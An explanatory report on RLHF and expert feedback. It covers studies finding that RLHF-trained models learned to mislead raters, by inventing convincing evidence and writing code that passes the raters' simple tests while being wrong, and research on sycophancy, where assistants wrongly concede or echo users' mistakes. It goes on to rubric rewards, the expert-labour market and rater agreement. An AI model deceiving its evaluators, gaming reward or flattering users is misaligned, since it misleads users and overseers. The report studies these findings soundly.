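Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce this result, using two tasks for which they could compute the true reward. In the first, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The gold labels, which were treated as the correct answers when checking ratings, came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the second, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS. The problems had an average of 34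 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

For question answering, the researchers trained a task-specific reward model to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest APPS tests. This reward's correlation with real raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

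Llama-2-7B answered the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. After training, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and both earned more money for correct verdicts.

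| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

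Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise in this rate. With the task-specific reward model, raters' judgements after training were less accurate than random guessing.

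The raters worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions in both cases. On the programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests.

On the question task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before and looked more convincing afterwards. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with figures on economic benefits, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out misleading fragments of the passage, made subtler reasoning errors, and was less likely to argue for one answer and then switch to the other.

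On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the rater wrote. One passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but had an easily visible error. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first. A rater who can't follow a program has to rely on tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

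As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true reward instead. Correctness improved and the models misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the effect.

The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. More importantly for non-expert oversight, the raters lacked time rather than expertise. They could all read the passages, and the programmers knew Python. It is reasonable to infer that raters who lack domain knowledge would have the same effect, because training reinforces highly rated answers, whatever the reason raters miss the errors. But people judging an unfamiliar subject may also be more cautious. After RLHF, the programmers labelled more of the wrong programs as correct, but most of the increase was in labels given with 75% confidence rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because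 the programmers knew the problems were hard.

### The dispute over the experiment's design

The most serious objection came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had wanted to build on the experiment. They reran the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They found two causes in the question task. The reward models saw the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy saw only the opening of the passage, which left roughly 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could improve little except how persuasive the policy sounded.

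A repeat of the training with the general reward model gave both models the full passage. It also switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the missing text removed again, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it did not fall as the training reward rose, so restoring the main flaws of the original experiment did not fully reproduce its result.

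The programming task had a milder version of the problem, because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun this task or the one with the task-specific reward model, or repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. But they doubt whether standard training on paid raters' judgments has effects as large as Wen and colleagues reported.

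Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They stand by their conclusion but concede that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

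The finding that people misjudged these models' answers more often after training still stands despite the critique. But the critique makes the experiment weak evidence of how often a well-built RLHF pipeline would produce such models, and the size of the effect is not a reliable estimate for commercial systems.

The missing passage is relevant to non-expert oversight because a reward model without it is much like a layperson reading a chemistry answer. Neither has the information needed to judge whether the answer is right. But Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage either to both models or to neither, whereas the worry about non-expert raters is that the model knows more than they do. Giving the passage only to the policy would be closer to that case, and would show whether a model that could answer correctly still learns to be merely persuasive.

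### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

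To see whether ratings encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of that size. In the formula from the worked example, with β at 0.2, a 56% preference becomes a 77% probability in the policy if the answers are otherwise equal.

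Optimisation had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made the repeated mistakes less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

Another of their experiments better represents raters who lack expertise than the one by Wen and colleagues. Crowdworkers with no internet access or other way to check facts compared a persuasive answer that endorsed a common misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Five people judged each pair, and the majority was still sometimes wrong on the harder cases, as one would expect if some of the errors were systematic.

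Later work has weakened the claim that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a model to grade how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

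Much of this preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference rose to 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable answer. The preference therefore depends heavily on who rates and what the developer asks them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that sound ratings can mislead a model. If users in a dataset are mostly right, the model may learn that agreement earns reward whether or not the user is right.

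*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training, on three benchmarks, to find when sycophancy appears. Before any preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. On the benchmark that measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a maths or medical question under pressure, preference training lowered the score for two of the three models.

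These models learned from preferences through direct preference optimization or a similar method, so the results may not apply to larger models trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Preference ratings could also have affected the models indirectly, if some of the example answers came from assistants already trained on such ratings. Even so, the results make it hard to blame raters for most of the sycophancy in these three models. The results do not measure how often a model learns false statements because its raters don't know the subject, since a model can get a drug interaction wrong without being sycophantic.

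Sharma and colleagues measured how much a more accurate signal could help when a model produces persuasive falsehoods. They instructed a version of Claude 1.3 to endorse misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers to each one, and used a reward model to choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 chose an answer that endorsed the misconception about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer would have chosen such an answer about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of answers contained no correction at all. In about half of all cases, therefore, the reward model chose a false answer when a truthful one was available.

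## How domain experts supply the training signal

Developers can hire a pharmacist to catch errors such as the advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin. But a pharmacist costs several times as much per hour as a crowdworker, and no developer could afford to have one read every answer a policy produces during training. Much recent work is therefore about getting more training signal from each hour of expert time.

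### From application to training data

Developers often find experts through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit them as contractors and sell their work. According to Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which is for graduates without a particular specialism, applicants send a résumé, talk for three minutes with an AI interviewer, and complete a short paid assessment. A company recruiting physicians or lawyers also needs to check their licences, since a résumé doesn't prove that somebody holds one.

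Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that such interviews assess technical depth but also analyse speech patterns and count filler words. On Reddit, it found people with doctorates who had failed to get work and saw no logic in who succeeded. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the interview picks the people who know most about their field. The interview may favour fluent speakers, much as lay raters favour fluent text.

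Once accepted, an expert usually starts by writing a prompt. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and maths problems that are hard enough for the model to get wrong, and then correct its answers. A question the model always answers well is of little use, because its answers leave nothing to improve. Questions that the model gets wrong are getting harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

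Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, bases her prompts on cases she has seen. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes how Chiao writes some prompts as a worried parent would and others in the jargon of an intake form. She steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

A pharmacist who asked about the sore knee and got the ibuprofen answer could turn that failure into several kinds of training data:

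| What the pharmacist produces | What developers use it for |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Practice for the policy, or a test question if they keep it out of training |
| An ideal answer | An example for the policy to imitate |
| A choice between two sampled answers | Training a reward model, or the policy directly through direct preference optimization |
| A correction of the model's answer | An example to imitate, or a comparison in which the corrected version wins |
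| A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for marking answers | Scoring new answers during reinforcement learning or testing |

An expert's correction shows what was wrong with an answer more precisely than a choice between two sampled answers does. Two sampled answers may differ in length, tone and a dozen facts, and the reward model has to infer which difference mattered. If a pharmacist changes only the sentence about ibuprofen, the reward model has just one difference to learn from.

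A second expert can then review the work, checking that the question has a defensible answer and that the corrections are right. This matters most for rubrics, because a mistake in a rubric affects every answer marked with it. Gold reports that Mercor's experts write their rubrics after consulting a team of others in their field, though experts don't always agree about what a good answer needs. In CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (September 2026), the head of the data company Snorkel AI says AI does much of the quality control, while experts devise the scenarios, tasks and rubrics.

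### How a rubric becomes a reward

A common way to score an answer against a rubric is:

score = points earned / positive points available

The pharmacist might write these four criteria for the question about the sore knee:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +5 |
| Tells him to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any painkiller | +3 |
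| Suggests rest and ice | +2 |
| Says that he can take ibuprofen | −4 |

Another answer might warn about bleeding and suggest rest and ice, but then say that a few days of ibuprofen with food should be fine. It would meet the first, third and fourth criteria and score (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. The original answer, which suggested ibuprofen without mentioning bleeding, scores (2 − 4)/10 = −0.2. The denominator includes only the positive criteria, so an answer that meets all of them and avoids the error scores 1.

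The weights matter as much as the criteria. An answer that says only "ask your pharmacist before taking anything" scores 0.3, the same as the answer that warns about bleeding and then recommends the drug anyway. If the pharmacist thinks the second answer is worse, she has to increase its penalty. With a penalty of −6, it would score 0.1.

A layperson could easily use this rubric to check whether an answer mentions bleeding. Marking answers against the rubric takes much less expertise than writing it. In practice, a language model called a model grader usually does the marking in place of a human.

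To turn the scores into changes in the policy, developers often use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, their mean is 0.6 and their advantages are about −1.4, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The algorithm then computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

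In one experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts, each with an average of seven or eight expert-curated criteria. Over 50 training steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt, a model grader marked 12,800 answers for about $12. Marking them by hand would have been impractical, taking more than 210 hours at one minute per answer. The prompts tested instruction following, not specialist knowledge. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then declined in the last two of five passes through the data.

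Each rubric in that experiment was used to grade about 40 answers, and a longer run could reuse it for thousands. A comparison is harder to reuse because it concerns two particular answers, and the policy's later answers may look different. But a rubric applies only to the prompt it was written for, while a reward model trained on comparisons can score answers to prompts that no expert has seen.

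### Two experiments with rubric rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, July 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Instead of experts, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers that came with the questions. The paper treats these answers as a substitute for expert guidance, although stronger models may have written some of them.

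The researchers labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer earned points for avoiding them. An answer's score was the points it earned divided by the sum of all the weights. The researchers also tried giving the grader, GPT-4o-mini, the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked best overall.

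The baseline models were copies of the same model trained on scores from 1 to 10 that the grader gave without a rubric. The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a rise from 24% to 31.4% would count as 31%.

The lead was small over another baseline, in which the grader scored each answer by comparing it with the reference. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the grader a good answer, in whatever form. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini both to train the models and to grade their HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may come from the policy adapting to how that particular model grades. The gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller but mostly avoids this problem, because the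 test has an answer key.

A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. This is probably because graders can apply the "correct information" criterion only if they already know what is correct.

For a narrow task, though, one list may be enough. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Judging a query there can require knowledge of regulations and in-house terms.

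Experts graded about 100 question-rewrite pairs and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria. A rewrite should keep the user's meaning, preserve names and other key details, add distinguishing terms, and be a clean single-line query. A model grader then scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Training drew on about 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so criteria drawn from about 100 expert-graded examples were used to grade some 630,000 rewrites.

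The reward combined this rubric score with a graded measure of how well the search worked, partly to avoid groups in which every rewrite got the same score, because GRPO can't learn from them. If each rewrite in a group of eight has a 10% chance of passing a pass/fail test, all eight fail 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. With a pass/fail reward, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in score. The graded search measure raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%.

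| Search query | Answer found in the top three results |
|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 71.9% |
| Rewrite, trained on pass/fail reward | 68.0% |
| Rewrite, trained on graded search measure | 71.9% |
| Rewrite, trained on search measure and rubric | 74.0% |

Bansal and colleagues report gains of up to 6% over models trained on cruder rewards, but those models did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The gain over the unchanged question is about two points. Two other model graders, not used in training, also rated the final answers higher when the reward included the rubric, so the policy had probably not just learned to score well with the grader used in training.

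The experiment is weaker evidence about expertise. The researchers tested the method on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, rather than on financial documents. Their search measure relied on known answers, which would often be unavailable for the specialised tasks they have in mind. A careful layperson could probably have suggested all four criteria. They didn't test a rubric written by non-experts, so the study can't show whether the experts were necessary.

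### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues did compare the two directly. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's mark, without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
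| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

The model-written rubrics did slightly better than the physicians' when the model had reference answers to work from. The researchers call the two comparable, which seems right for a gap of 1.1 points on 1,000 conversations with no margins of error. They also say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed grading against a reference answer, but that difference is 0.3 points, so by the same standard the claim is overstated.

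Reference answers made a larger difference, adding 3.9 points to training with model-written rubrics and 7.8 points to training without rubrics. An expert's knowledge may therefore be just as useful when the expert writes a good answer and leaves the rubric to a model. How the developer uses that answer also matters, because the model trained to imitate expert answers scored lowest. However, HealthBench uses rubrics to grade answers, which put that model at a disadvantage because the others had trained on something closer to the test.

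Rubric writers may not need a reference answer. In a separate comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from less capable models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%.

Experts may still be better than models at anticipating mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score did not change. They suggest that these pitfalls were too vague, since predicting the most common or serious errors often takes experience in the field. The pharmacist's four-point deduction for recommending ibuprofen is the kind of criterion they mean.

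A model can also write a rubric for a question that a specialist would reject. One of the example questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, which is not a chemical term and presumably means emulsifiers. The model-written rubric gives four points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A chemist reviewing the question would probably have corrected it first. We can't tell from one example how common such errors are, but it shows that a rubric can reward answers for accepting a mistake in the question.

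Other research measures how closely model-written rubrics match expert ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote rubrics that matched poorly when they had no examples or other help, and did better after retrieving relevant domain knowledge. But two rubrics can use different words and still reward the same answers.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from automatically generated rubrics with scores from expert-written ones. Its method samples several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones, then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Across five benchmarks, its scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival automatic method's did. A model trained on its rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on a rival's. Both figures compare one automatic method with another,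 so they don't measure how much a developer would gain by paying an expert. The researchers work for Handshake AI, which recruits experts for AI training, so they have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate how well a model can replace experts.

### Expert labels and crowd labels

None of the studies here exactly matches the clearest test of whether expert ratings make a better model, which would be to train two copies of the same model on the same answers, one copy using experts' ratings and the other using laypeople's.

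*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputed the correct answers for a clinical benchmark, then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one on the original labels and one on the new ones. On 50 cases labelled by physicians, both copies started at 28% accuracy. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%.

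This is good evidence that wrong labels worsen a model's performance, even when the rest of its training stays the same. But the study compared older labels with recomputed ones, not crowdworkers' labels with physicians'. The test was also small, with each case worth two percentage points, and the advantage shrank to about one point on related tasks.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues, citing earlier studies, that existing reward models often already outperform non-expert raters and that only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If that is right, a developer gains little by training a good reward model on more lay ratings, however cheap they are. This does not establish how much a given number of expert ratings would help.

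The case for expert data is strong in principle, but researchers have not measured the size of its benefit well. The evidence is better for giving a grader a sound answer than for having an expert write each rubric. Laboratories' spending on experts suggests that they expect the data to improve training, but they also buy it to test models, which requires expert judgment even if training does not.

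### The trade in expert labour

The companies that supply experts have grown quickly, but the size of their workforce is uncertain. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. According to Dagens PS, he told Fast Company that the network had over 100,000. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story from August, puts the number of contractors Mercor pays at 30,000 and repeats the company's claim that they receive more than $4 million a day in total.

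If $4 million were split among five million people, each would get 80 cents, so the five million figure probably counts everyone who has registered. If it were split among 30,000, each would get about $133, or a little over an hour's pay at the average rates Mercor gives.

Surge AI has hundreds of thousands of workers, according to Fast Company, and Snorkel AI claims tens of thousands of specialists. These totals aren't comparable, since they may include generalists or people with no current work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform that researchers also use to recruit people for studies.

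Gold says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use this kind of work. Dagens PS lists the same three companies and Meta as customers of Surge AI. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Foody claims every frontier laboratory as a customer and says large companies in other industries are now buying the same services to adapt models to their own work.

Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports Foody's claim that annualised gross revenue had reached $3 billion. Gross revenue appears to include the money Mercor passes on to contractors. Bianet put annualised gross revenue at roughly $2 billion in June. Contractor payments of $4 million a day come to about $1.5 billion a year, so contractors may receive around three quarters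 of gross revenue.

Pay varies widely by profession and platform. The rates below come from advertisements, several of them through Emarat Al Youm's *تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه* (2026), a newspaper report that draws on other outlets:

| Profession (platform, where known) | Advertised hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Mercor) | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Psychiatrists (Mercor) | up to $350 | Emarat Al Youm |
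| Lawyers (Mercor) | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Finance specialists (Mercor) | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Consultants and investment bankers (Surge AI) | $300–500 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Chemists with advanced degrees (Alignerr) | up to $200 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalists (Mercor) | $50–60 | Mercor |

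Mercor's own figures for its average rate range from $105 to $125 an hour. Using data from salary websites, the company put the average for AI trainers in general at $31. Pay also varies widely by platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, reports that in December 2026 the best-paying platform for US roles in law, medicine and finance advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying advertised $24.

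Experts can earn much less than the advertised rate suggests. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, whom it called Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading laboratory. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, so she spent unpaid hours refreshing her screen for new tasks. Her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Another expert, who worked for the Russian company Yandex, praised his team leaders but lost his work without notice when a two-year project ended.

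Interviews with two anonymous workers can't show how common such treatment is, and some people earn good money from the work. One physician told Fast Company that his hourly pay at Mercor matched his pay as a doctor. But the complaints have reached the courts. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over issues including contractors' employment status, unpaid waiting and invasive monitoring. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft and worker misclassification. Mercor faces several lawsuits over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

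These conditions may affect the training data as well as the workers. Victoria described rubrics that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them. If a developer pays physicians for their knowledge but allows them only a few minutes per task, the data may capture little of that knowledge.

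## How reliable expert judgments are

Two physicians can judge the same answer differently. A developer who asks only one of them can't detect the disagreement and trains the model on that physician's rating. Researchers therefore check expert ratings by having several experts judge the same answers and measuring how often they agree.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading when most answers get the same verdict, because even careless raters will then agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

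κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is what two raters would reach if each accepted the same share of answers as before but picked them at random. Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Second physician accepts | Second physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First physician rejects | 10 | 10 |

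When two physicians each accept 80 of the same 100 answers and agree on 80 of them, their raw agreement is 80%. By chance alone, they would both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each physician had accepted only half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

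In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who marked five models' answers agreed on 80% to 89% of them, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.56 to 0.66.

Kappa can also make raters look worse than they are. Two clinicians in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) scored how reasonable a model's labels for health queries were. They gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18, because nearly all the scores were close to the maximum. There were so few bad labels to find that the low kappa is little evidence that the clinicians would have disagreed about bad ones.

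Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but also works for more than two raters and for numerical scales. None of these measures shows whether the raters are right.

### Why physicians disagree

The physicians who helped build HealthBench also judged whether models' answers met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which was one answer judged against one criterion.

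About 77% of the verdicts were positive, so chance alone would produce roughly 65% agreement. The formula above then gives a kappa a little under 0.4.

If every case has a true verdict, and physicians err independently and equally often, a 22.5% split rate means each physician is wrong about 13% of the time. Random errors at that rate would make training less efficient but would rarely reverse what the policy learns. The true error rate could be higher, though, because a mistake that both physicians make doesn't show up as disagreement.

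Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the verdicts, a measure of how much they differ from one another, into three parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first figure means some physicians are stricter than others, but not by much. Removing the verdicts of seven outliers reduced the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain little by screening out unusually strict or lenient physicians. The effect on training would be larger if the whole group were too lenient, but the first figure can't measure that.

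The second figure means that answers meet some criteria more often than others, not that the criteria cause the disagreement. When the researchers analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, so rewriting the rubric would probably prevent few disagreements.

The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between answers, some of which meet a criterion while others don't. Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the case itself, so it can't separate these differences from the two causes they give for this share, which are physicians reacting differently to particular cases and the same physician judging differently on different days.

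A rough calculation separates disagreement between physicians from real differences between answers. When pairs of physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of it. The 81.8% that remains after removing the shares for physician and criterion therefore consists of nearly 60 points of disagreement and a little over 20 points of real differences between answers.

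Most of the disagreement is specific to the case, so developers have no simple rule for preventing it. The length of the answer and the wording of the criterion barely predicted which cases would split the physicians. Because 94.1% of the cases had only two verdicts, most splits were ties. Asking more physicians about each case would help if their errors are random.

One cause did stand out. Physicians had separately labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

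| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55. Real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Perhaps physicians agree that a good answer should admit when the evidence is unsettled. But if a conversation leaves out the patient's age or other medicines, each physician may assume something different.

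Developers can reduce this disagreement by adding the missing details to their prompts. But real users often leave such details out, so developers also need to train the policy on incomplete questions. A criterion for those questions could list the details that the answer should include a request for. Neither change would eliminate most of the disagreement, since the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of its variation.

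*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared the verdicts of 90 physicians with those of another 45 on the same answers to Chinese medical questions. The answers on which the two groups agreed least were often plausible but didn't spell out when to seek emergency care, which medicines to avoid or how to follow up. One physician may give credit for advice that an answer only implies, while another may want it stated.

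### Agreement in other fields

Lawyers also disagree about marks. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers scored models' answers to bar exam questions from 1 to 10, and their scores had an alpha of 0.74. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts marked 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70 but differed by an average of 1.95 points.

Two lawyers' marks can be highly correlated even if one consistently gives lower marks than the other. This difference would matter if a developer combined their marks or kept only answers above a certain mark, but not if the developer trained a reward model on comparisons, because both lawyers would still prefer the same answer.

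Agreement was somewhat lower when lawyers had to sort texts into categories or decide whether they complied with a law. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers assessed whether descriptions of AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Three of them judged each text, and alpha was 0.651, which the researchers considered too low for strong conclusions. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three annotators with legal training reached an alpha of 0.615 on 500 queries. At least two of the three chose the same label on 96% of the queries, but this is weak evidence of agreement, since two out of three people must always agree when there are only two labels.

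How much scientists agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts judged whether scientific laws proposed by models were valid, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. In *HypER* (2025), three experts judged how relevant scientific papers were, with kappas from 0.25 to 0.47. Validity can be tested fairly precisely, whereas relevance depends on what a scientist thinks is worth pursuing.

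Asking experts narrower questions can help them agree. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a tool that splits a legal answer into separate points for experts to judge one at a time. It improved two legal experts' agreement about correctness by 11%, but their agreement about relevance stayed low. The researchers were testing their own tool, though the result fits the contrast between the two groups of scientists.

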